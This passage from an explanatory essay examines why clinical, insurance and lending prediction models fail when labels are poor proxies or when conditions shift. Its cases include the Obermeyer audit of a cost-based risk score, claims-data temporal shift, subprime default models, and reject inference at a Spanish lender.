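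As in the tests of the Epic model, a high AUROC is easier to reach because many visitors to emergency departments are at low risk. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over levels of sensitivity. It was between 0.177 and 0.252, so even a model that ranks patients this well would, at a typical threshold, produce several false alarms for each case of sepsis it detects.

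Good results at a new hospital show that the patterns a model relies on also hold there, but the model could still depend on what doctors already suspect. If doctors at Duke and Summa give the same medicines when they suspect sepsis, a model that uses those medicines will do well at both, even if its alerts come too late to help. Kamran's timing test of the Epic model checks for that problem more directly than testing at another hospital does.

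The evaluation was not fully independent of the developers. Five people worked on both the evaluation and *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), which tested a Duke sepsis model on held-out patients and on patients from a later period. Their involvement may have helped Summa prepare the data correctly, and another hospital might not have that help.

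A commercial sepsis model for children did not transfer as well. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested it at two emergency departments of a large children's health system, where nurses saw its alerts. It predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported. The researchers give local workflows, record-keeping and patient populations as possible explanations, but they don't trace the loss to a specific feature. Their test also accounted for when alerts appeared in practice, and this stricter standard may explain part of the gap.

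Care became somewhat faster after the hospitals introduced the alerts. The average time to a first dose of antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and children received intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from about 6% (45 of 741) to 5% (52 of 1,114), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

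## Health insurance: spending in place of illness, and claims that change by year

Testing a model at a new hospital shows whether it still predicts its label there, but not whether the label was the right thing to predict. A widely used American risk score predicted its label about equally well for Black and white patients but failed to flag many of the sicker Black patients.

Health systems use the score to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) cite industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The tool they audited is Impact Pro, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum sells Impact Pro and is a division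 of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

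At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often may have illnesses that were never diagnosed.

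The gap arose from the model's label, which was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The model predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but they can't separate these with their data.

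If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the audit found that

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

Suppose spending is $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000, so a perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, white patients need four conditions to get in and Black patients need five.

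The features predicted spending as well in use as they had in training, unlike the feature at the invented hospital B, which stopped predicting the label. There was therefore no spurious correlation in the sense of a link between feature and label that breaks down. The fault was in using cost as a measure of need, and external validation on cost would not have revealed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost, which insurers record reliably, would also have passed a conventional check of the measure itself.

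### Choosing a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race as a feature. The table describes the top 3% of scores among the remaining patients.

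| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. It also predicted cost less well, since the selected patients accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%.

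The same paper also reports a simulation in which the Black share of patients above the commercial score's 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above that line with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' actual conditions in the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody knows in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better model couldn't be expected to reach it.

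Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A program with limited places should ideally take the patients it would help most, who may not be the sickest. As with the pneumonia patients, records of usual care don't show what would happen to each person with and without the extra help. Health systems assume that greater need means greater benefit, and the audit relies on the same assumption.

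### The developer's response

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build this experimental change into a future version of the product.

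UnitedHealth publicly defended the existing model, telling the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The claim was true, but predicting cost was the problem, because hospitals were using the score to judge who needed care. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it.

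More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, though he didn't name them. But not every score of this type has to show the same gap. Milliman (2020), another vendor, tested two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. It had an obvious interest in the result, and found no sign of racial bias by a definition taken from the 2019 audit.

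### Why reading the features would not have exposed it

Impact Pro's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. If the developer had built the model as a GAM, its curves would have shown that people with heart failure, many prescriptions or high past spending tend to cost more next year. These patterns are correct, and none looks odd as the asthma term did. Deleting suspicious features and measuring accuracy on cost would also have found nothing, because the problem was the use of cost in place of illness, not inaccurate predictions of cost.

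Sometimes a model's features can be a warning sign. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening. These have no direct bearing on stroke but are common in people who use a lot of health care. A doctor who saw the list might suspect that the model was partly predicting who gets diagnosed.

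The choice of features can also make a bad label more or less harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this question using the same case. Suppose a model is given each patient's distance from a specialist. Distance may predict spending well, because people who live far away go less often, even if it is only weakly related to how ill they are. Adding it would then improve the prediction of cost but worsen the ranking by need.

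What exposed the fault in Impact Pro was a comparison between its scores and an outcome that it had not been trained on. Obermeyer recommended this approach to the Senate committee. A buyer or regulator states what a score is supposed to predict, then checks the predictions against that target in independent data, overall and for each protected group. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the vendor can keep its trade secrets. It does require a good measurement of the target, which insurance claims alone may not provide. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such evaluations free of charge.)

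### A scan of 1,010 prediction tasks

A second weakness of claims data is that they change with medical practice, billing rules and recording habits. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) measured how often this makes a model outdated within a year. Their data covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

The researchers chose 242 outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. For each outcome and each year, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether the outcome would occur in the next three months. They gave the models more than 15,000 features, most of which recorded what had appeared in a patient's claims over the previous 30 days. Prediction dates ran from 2015 to 2020, which allowed five year-to-year comparisons for laboratory results and procedures,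 but only three for diagnoses, because the researchers needed a longer history to be sure that a diagnosis was new. Counting each outcome once for each comparison gave 1,010 tasks.

To check whether a task had shifted, Ji and colleagues compared last year's model with one trained on this year's data, testing both on the same held-out patients from this year. They counted a task as shifted only if the new model was clearly better. A drop in the old model's AUROC would not be enough to show a shift, because the outcome may have become harder to predict, in which case a new model would do no better.

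The two tests often give different results. A 2017 model for slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did about equally badly, so there was no need to replace the old one. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model's AUROC rose in 2020, but a 2020 model did much better. Ji's test did not flag 35 of the 72 tasks that the simple test flagged, and it flagged 61 that the simple test missed.

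To rule out chance, the researchers randomly swapped the two models' rankings for some patients and recalculated the gap in AUROC. They did this 2,000 times and counted how often the shuffled gap was larger than the real one. They swapped all of a patient's rows together, because a patient's data are similar from month to month. With so many tasks, some gaps would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the findings. They also ignored gaps of 0.01 or less.

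| Outcome | Shifted tasks before 2020 | Shifted tasks in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses | 2 of 200 | 33 of 100 |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 | 10 of 42 |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 32 of 400 | 19 of 100 |
| All | 36 of 768 (4.7%) | 62 of 242 (25.6%) |

Across all years, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted. In ordinary years, a one-year-old model for a diagnosis or procedure almost always had as good an AUROC as a new one. Because the scan compared AUROC, however, it could miss a loss of calibration, which would be serious for an insurer estimating next year's costs.

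### Shifts in smaller groups

Ji and colleagues also searched for subgroups in which the old model did worse than the new one, and found at least one in 93.0% of tasks. They marked each row by whether the new model's prediction was closer to the outcome than the old model's. They then trained a decision tree to predict these marks, and tested the gap in AUROC between the two models among the held-out patients the tree selected.

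The 93.0% is much weaker evidence than the 9.7%, because the tree could use the outcome as well as the features. Ji and colleagues allowed this because if cancer screening started at 45 instead of 50, for example, an old model would fail mainly on people aged 45 to 50 who then got a diagnosis. But the method can also produce a group that favours the new model when nothing has changed. Two models might differ only by chance, with the new one giving slightly higher risks to people with back pain and slightly lower risks to people with a cough. The new model would then be better at ranking a group made up of back-pain patients who had the outcome and cough patients who didn't, even in held-out data.

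For one outcome, the researchers checked that two models from the same year differed less than models from successive years. This check doesn't show how often the search would report a subgroup in data with no real change. An insurer also couldn't use such a subgroup to decide whose predictions to distrust, because membership in it may depend on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

### What had changed

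Some of the laboratory shifts came from a change in how results were recorded. Laboratories estimate kidney function with a formula, and many switched formulas between 2017 and 2018. The claims data stored results from the two formulas under different names, so a 2017 model could correctly predict poor kidney function in a 2018 patient and still be marked wrong. When Ji and colleagues merged the six kidney outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients. This resembles the change of item numbers at the Boston hospital, except that here the label's name changed.

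Most of the shifts in 2020 probably came from the pandemic. The researchers compared April to December 2020 with the same months of 2019 and found 781 features whose frequency had changed. Office visits, screening and routine blood tests fell, while telemedicine rose. Diabetes claims became rarer but prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, became more common, which suggests people were still ill but were seeing doctors less. A missing diabetes claim was therefore weaker evidence of good health than a year earlier.

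The researchers tried to repair a 2019 model for headaches without using outcomes from 2020. Using a year of past claims instead of 30 days raised its AUROC on 2020 patients from 0.616 to 0.678. This was better than a new model with the 30-day window (0.634), but worse than a new model with the one-year window (0.692). Using only prescriptions and demographics, which the pandemic had disturbed less, lowered the old model's AUROC to 0.581.

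The clearest example of a feature losing its meaning involves inpatient consultations, in which a hospital doctor asks a specialist for an opinion. Between 2018 and 2019, the consultation rate among patients with heart failure fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, and the model's weight for heart failure changed sign, although heart failure was about as common as before. Ji and colleagues traced the change to Medicare, which they say had stopped paying for these consultations. The consultation rate fell from 1.3% to 0.4% among members of Medicare plans and stayed at 0.4% among everyone else.

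The model had no column for Medicare. Heart failure appeared in the recent claims of nearly 2% of Medicare members but fewer than 0.1% of other people, so heart failure had partly served as a proxy for Medicare coverage. The researchers date the new policy to March 2018 without citing a document, and the high rate for 2018 as a whole suggests that much of the change came later. But the difference between Medicare members and everyone else is strong evidence that payment rules caused the change.

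This comes close to a full demonstration of a spurious correlation, because the model used the feature and the feature's link with the outcome changed for a known reason. The loss was modest, with the old model reaching an AUROC of 0.741 in 2019 against 0.760 for a new one. Ji and colleagues did not isolate how much of that loss heart failure caused. When they scaled down the old model's predictions for patients with heart failure or narrowed coronary arteries, a diagnosis that had shifted in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.712. One likely reason is that fewer than 8% of Medicare members had either diagnosis in their recent claims, so the correction missed most of the people affected. Dropping every feature without a stable weight lowered the AUROC even more, to 0.705.

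A fourth shift occurred among people who had recently left a nursing facility. The share who received nursing care within three months rose from 16% to 55% in 2016. The cause is uncertain, but Ji and colleagues suggest that hospitals facing penalties for readmissions had begun sending sicker patients to these facilities.

### Motor, home and life insurance

Cost is a reasonable label for an insurer that wants to predict cost. If UnitedHealth had used Impact Pro only to forecast spending, the audit's main finding would not have counted against the model. A pricing model can still fail when the link between its features and claims changes, but there is much less public evidence about this than about failures in hospital models.

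Some public evidence concerns changes in the overall claim rate. *Dynamic online prediction model and its application to automobile claim frequency data* (2023) uses about 440,000 Chinese motor insurance contracts from 2010 to 2015. The share of contracts without a claim rose over the period, especially in the last year, which the paper attributes to reforms of pricing, fees and coverage. A model fitted to the early years would tend to predict too many claims in 2015, but this can happen even if the model uses no spurious features.

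The problem is more acute for driverless cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) points out that the risk in a new city differs from the risk in existing ones, and that any software update may change how often a car crashes. To set prices with little direct experience, it proposes combining the operator's record elsewhere with claims from human drivers in similar areas and in the newest cars. It doesn't document a failure.

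A feature's correlation with past claims can't show that it will predict claims after a reform or in a new market. The test-order flag at hospital A, for example, also correlated with risk. Insurers argue that their data are sound because the data correlate with risk. Carrier Management (2025) quotes an industry argument that calling risk-based pricing biased would mean that the data do not represent the policyholder's risk, and that insurance law already forbids using such data.

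Regulators have published more about how insurers govern their models than about how well the models work. Surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators, found that 92% of health insurers, 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI or planned to. Nearly a third of the health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias, according to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, although the NAIC had recommended such tests since 2023. Even a bias test may not reveal whether a feature has stopped predicting claims.

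Regulators have begun to inspect insurers' AI more closely. Twelve states joined a pilot of an NAIC tool for evaluating it, according to Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes regulators making AI governance part of their examinations of insurers. Gambrill's *Regulator turns eye towards how insurers use data to set rates* (2026) reports that insurers in Ontario can expect more scrutiny of how they use data. However, officials running the American pilot said that some information might stay confidential, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. An examiner could therefore find a failing feature in a pricing model, and the insurer could fix it, without outside researchers learning of it.

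## Lending models when borrowers, lenders or the economy change

Lenders reveal little more about their models than insurers do, but outside economists have used detailed records of American mortgages to test default models on millions of loans. The best-documented failure concerns subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit histories. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied about 2.9 million of these loans, issued between 1997 and 2006.

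### What loan officers stopped asking

Securitization bundles loans and passes the borrowers' payments to the investors who buy the bundle. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to look beyond the application form. A loan officer might ask how secure the applicant's job is and whether any large expenses are coming up, two examples given in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*. Economists call this soft information because nobody outside the lender can verify it. Investors who buy loans see only hard information, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They pay the same for loans with the same hard information, so a lender that plans to sell a loan gains nothing by collecting soft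 information.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of the price. Twenty of them have insecure jobs and a 40% risk of default, and the other 80 have a 10% risk. A lender that interviews everyone lends only to the 80, and a model trained on its records learns a risk of 10%. If the lender stops interviewing, it lends to all 100, and 16 default. No applicant has become riskier and the recorded features are the same, but the risk associated with them has risen from 10% to 16%. This is concept shift, caused by the lender's incentives. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated while people behaved one way may no longer hold once their incentives change.

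Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was still fairly low. The model used the borrower's FICO score (the standard American credit score), the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few other loan terms to predict default within 24 months. It had separate weights for low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. For fully documented loans, a FICO score 70 points higher cut the predicted odds of default by almost half.

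The weight on down payments for low-documentation loans resembles the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Among these loans, borrowers with smaller down payments were slightly less likely to default, other things being equal. Rajan and colleagues suggest that the interest rate already reflected part of the risk, and that lenders had checked these applicants more thoroughly. If the second explanation is right, the weight was correct only as long as lenders kept making those checks.

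They then applied the model, unchanged, to later loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors that they report.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
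| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Loans from 2005 defaulted more often than loans from 2001, although the model rated them about half as risky, partly because the average FICO score had risen from 611 to 639.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low FICO scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among 2006 loans, the error shrank by about 8 percentage points for every 70-point increase in FICO score. Rajan and colleagues expected this, because soft information matters most when the hard information looks poor. But the pattern is weak evidence for their explanation, because almost anything that raised everyone's risk would produce a similar one. If a shock adds 1 to every borrower's log-odds of default, a 5% risk becomes 12.5% and a 15% risk becomes 32%, so a model that missed the shock would make a larger error for the riskier borrower.

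Comparing loans with and without proof of income is more useful. Both kinds were common in the same neighbourhoods, so they faced similar local economies, but a loan officer's questions matter more when the file contains no payslips. Rajan and colleagues fitted a separate model for each kind and refitted it each year on all earlier loans. For 2006 loans, the average error was 20.1 percentage points without full documentation and 9.8 with it. The gap was 4.7 points for 2005 loans and 1.7 for 2004 loans. There was no gap in 2001 and 2002, although securitization was already spreading.

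A check on the years before the boom also supports their account. Models fitted to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s were off by only about 1 point for loans from 1999 and 2000, an error small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody could observe the soft information directly, but its disappearance affected interest rates. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using anything else to set rates. The published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

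### House prices as the rival explanation

A borrower in trouble can usually sell the house and repay the loan when house prices are rising, but after prices fall the house may be worth less than the debt. American house prices fell sharply during this period, which could explain the surge in defaults even if lenders had not changed how they chose borrowers.

The timing rules this out for the earlier loans. The national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so prices were generally rising during the 24 months that counted for loans made in 2004 or earlier. The model still underpredicted the default rate on those loans by 4 to 8 percentage points.

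For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues added to the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known in advance. Yearly refitting had already reduced the average error to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 for 2006. Adding the price changes reduced it to 4.9 and 6.1, so house prices account for about 40% of the error left after refitting in 2005 and 60% in 2006.

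The true share due to house prices may be larger. The model learned their effect mostly from years when prices rose, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. State averages also hide steeper local declines. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that borrowers and investors acted rationally given far too optimistic beliefs about house prices. Such beliefs could explain most of the losses on loans from 2006 without explaining the errors on earlier loans.

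Rajan and colleagues also considered whether cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. If so, interest rates should have varied more among borrowers with the same FICO score, because lenders would charge the riskier ones more. Instead, rates varied less, and the drop was largest at low scores.

### Default models after the crisis

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, find securitization an insufficient explanation, because default models kept failing after 2008, when private firms almost stopped securitizing mortgages. Using data on mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, they trained a separate model on each year's loans and tested it on the loans from every other year.

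A logistic regression trained on home-purchase loans from 2007 predicted more than four times as many defaults as occurred among loans from 2015. A model trained on 2015 loans missed 84% of the defaults among 2007 loans, and one trained on loans from only a year earlier, 2006, missed 37%.

Kiefer and Mayock then added changes in county house prices, county unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. After this, the 37% shortfall fell to 12%, but a model trained on 2009 loans still predicted 42% too many defaults in 2015. Random forests, which can fit more complicated patterns, were usually worse than logistic regression.

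The weights also changed. Among home-purchase loans from 2007, borrowers who put down almost nothing were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who put down at least 40%. Among loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. Some of that decline reflects a better economy, because the overall default rate fell from 11.8% to 1.8%. But the effect of the down payment fell to a twentieth of its earlier level, while the default rate fell only to about a sixth, so the down payment had lost much of its importance.

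Kiefer and Mayock think this happens because lenders' data describe borrowers at the start of a loan, whereas defaults depend on what happens afterwards. A small down payment, for example, raises the risk of default much more if house prices later fall than if they rise. Their work shows that default models can fail without a securitization boom, but not that the boom was harmless. It also doesn't explain why the errors on 2006 loans were twice as large without full documentation.

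Rajan and colleagues warn that collecting more years of data can make matters worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock, however, found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable, though it did little for random forests.

### Scorecards trained only on accepted applicants

In the example of the 100 applicants, the lender's early records don't show whether the 20 rejected people would have repaid a loan. Every credit scoring model, or scorecard, has this gap because it is trained on accepted applicants but has to score everyone who applies.

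How much harm this does depends on how the lender makes its decisions. Let x be an applicant's recorded features and y whether the applicant would default. If the lender decides purely by a score calculated from x, then

P(accepted | x, y) = P(accepted | x).

Accepted applicants are then representative of all applicants with the same features, and the model merely lacks examples of some kinds of people. The equation fails if loan officers overrule the score because of information missing from the data, such as a court judgment over a debt. Accepted applicants are then safer than rejected ones with the same features, and the model underestimates the risk of people those officers would have rejected. The lenders in the subprime study selected borrowers in this second way until they stopped gathering soft information.

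In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could measure the effect because Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain, had approved some applications at random. Their data had 2,409 features for each application. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

| Applications | Number | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the normal way | 39,579 | 39% |
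| Rejected | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random group is typical, somewhere between 73% and 84% of the people it normally refused would have had bad loans. (The dataset must leave out many refusals, since it contains twice as many accepted applications as rejected ones.)

Kozodoi and colleagues first measured how far a lender would misjudge its scorecard's performance by testing it only on accepted applicants. The estimate of AUROC was typically off by 0.12. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the whole applicant pool did not improve the estimate.

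Their own method, Bayesian evaluation, reduced the error to 0.01. It uses an existing scorecard to estimate each rejected applicant's probability of default, then randomly draws an outcome using that probability. The lender calculates the AUROC over all applicants, accepted and rejected, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. The method depends on the existing scorecard being roughly right, but in simulations even poor guesses about the rejected applicants worked better than leaving them out.

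In one of these simulations, a lender repeatedly accepted the applicants with the best scores, waited for their outcomes and retrained its model. From ordinary testing on accepted applicants, the lender expected a default rate of about 1.4% among the next people it would accept, but the true rate was about 21%.

The second experiment compared ways of using rejected applicants in training. The table shows results for the people Monedo approved at random. The last column is the share of bad loans if a lender accepts the applicants with the best scores, averaged over acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

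| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Model acceptance and default together (Heckman) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole pool | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning, Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, sets aside the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because a model trained on accepted applicants can't predict their outcomes reliably. It also sets aside those who are most like the accepted applicants, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels the remaining cases it is most confident about, and the final model trains on these and the accepted applicants. The process repeats until Bayesian evaluation shows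 no further improvement.

Correcting for rejected applicants, rather than leaving them out, would help a lender avoid about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Kozodoi and colleagues call the potential of such corrections modest and see more value in better testing. They estimate that using Bayesian evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

The Heckman method is meant for cases where unrecorded information affects who gets a loan. In the simulations, it did best when people overruled more than a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. It may have helped so little at Monedo because loans there were approved automatically. A bank whose staff often overrule the scorecard could get a different result.

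These results come from one lender and only 1,967 random approvals, and several of the researchers had worked at Monedo. Such evidence is still rare, because most studies of rejected applicants have to test their corrections on accepted ones. About 1,300 of the random loans went bad, which helps explain why so few lenders collect such data. The experiment shows that selection distorts both training and testing, but it doesn't identify a particular feature that misled the model.

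### Phones, email addresses and other stand-ins

Some lenders also use an applicant's digital footprint, the traces people leave when they visit or register on a website, such as their device type and email provider. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed more than 250,000 observations and found that a few simple footprint variables predict default about as well as a credit bureau score. These variables work about equally well for people without a credit score. The footprint also adds to the bureau's information, and Berg and colleagues report that using it reduces default rates.

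It is less clear how long such associations last. The type of phone an applicant uses presumably predicts default because it is associated with income, age or habits, and those links depend on prices and fashion. An expensive phone may be a sign of money, but it becomes a weaker sign once the model is cheap second-hand. People can also change their email address in minutes, whereas a record of punctual payments takes years to build, so a footprint feature could stop working once applicants learn that lenders use it. It is therefore important to retest these features on later applicants, although this doesn't show that any of them has failed. Xin Wang's conference discussion of the study, *Discussion of “On the Rise of FinTechs”* (2019), also raised questions about how the sample was selected and what the results mean for longer-term loans.

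VoxEU's *Digital footprints and credit scoring* mentions another concern, statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by their group's average. A model can do this without recording the group, by using a feature that is a proxy for race, sex or age.

Economists at the Federal Reserve tested ordinary credit features for this problem. They had 232,467 credit records from June 2003, most matched to Social Security data on race, sex and age, and could see who had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment by December 2004. They followed the industry's usual steps to build a scoring model, choosing from 312 candidate features. Then they refitted the model in ways that removed the influence of a group characteristic, for instance by using only people of the same race. A feature that had predicted default solely by indicating race would lose its weight in the refitted model.

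Removing the influence of race or sex changed average scores by less than 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the model's features were probably not standing in for either. The researchers found a problem only with age, which they traced to the average age of a person's credit accounts. In the part of the model for people with clean records, the weights for the account ages typical of people over 61 and people under 31 differed by 0.72, compared with about 0.97 in the age-neutral versions.

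Account age predicts default better among people of the same age than between people of different ages, and pooling everyone made it look less important than it is. The ordinary model therefore gave older people scores that were slightly too low and younger people scores that were slightly too high. One might expect the opposite, because older people have older accounts and default less, so account age could have got some of its weight by indicating age.

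Average scores still differed substantially between racial groups, and the study did not test whether its label, default, is a fair measure of how reliable a borrower is. The audit of Impact Pro did question that model's label. The study also covers only one 18-month period, so it can't show whether the features related to default in the same way afterwards.

### A higher default rate with the same ranking

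The meaning of a default label can also change slightly from year to year, because whether a borrower defaults depends on the economy and the terms of the loan as well as on the borrower. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in public data from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained models on 134,804 loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted.

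They fixed their tests and thresholds before interpreting the results. The models ranked borrowers in 2016 about as well as before, defined in advance as a fall in AUROC of less than 0.02. New models trained on 2016 loans did little better on the same test loans. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison with insurance claims. However, the predicted risks were too low.

Shoeibi and colleagues largely fixed this by adding the same amount to every borrower's log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk matched the actual default rate in 2016. If borrowers had otherwise looked the same in both years, the amount would be about 0.5, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into about 15%. A lender couldn't have made this correction in 2016, because it would not yet have known how many of those loans would default.

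The pattern suggests that overall risk rose without much change in what the features meant. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine the cause from the public data. To check how sensitive their tests were, they changed 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the 2016 labels according to two features, the FICO score and the debt-to-income ratio. The tests detected only the larger changes, so one feature could have lost some of its meaning undetected.

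### Tracing a scorecard's decline

Banks often monitor scorecards with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, across all possible cut-off scores, between the share of defaulters who score below the cut-off and the share of other borrowers who do. If 60% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers score below the cut-off where the difference is largest, the KS statistic is 0.40. Large enough falls set off internal investigations, which validators often conduct case by case, according to Yiqing Wang's *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026). Wang, a model validator at Citigroup, proposes a fixed order of steps instead.

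Suppose the KS statistic falls from 0.40 to 0.32, a drop of 20%, and the bank investigates any drop of more than 10%. The validator first resamples both sets of borrowers many times to see how much the drop varies by chance. If its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 26%, the whole interval is above the bank's 10% limit and the investigation continues.

The validator next adjusts for changes in the product mix by leaving out products that the bank sold in only one of the two periods and reweighting the old borrowers to match the current mix. If car loans have gone from 50% to 80% of the total, each old car loan counts 1.6 times. If the old KS statistic would have been 0.36 with today's mix, the drop to 0.32 is 11%, which is still too large.

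The third step is to reweight the old borrowers again so that their features, such as income and credit score, also match those of current borrowers. If this brings the old figure down to 0.33, most of the decline comes from covariate shift. The bank's current borrowers are harder to tell apart, and the scorecard may work as well as before. If the old figure stays at 0.36, the remaining drop is consistent with concept shift, and the bank may need a new model.

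Yiqing Wang tested the framework in simulations, not on a real bank's failing scorecard. Even a large remainder at the end wouldn't show which feature's meaning had changed. Like AUROC, the KS statistic depends only on how a model ranks borrowers, so a bank that monitored only KS would have missed the LendingClub problem.

### Why lenders' own failures stay private

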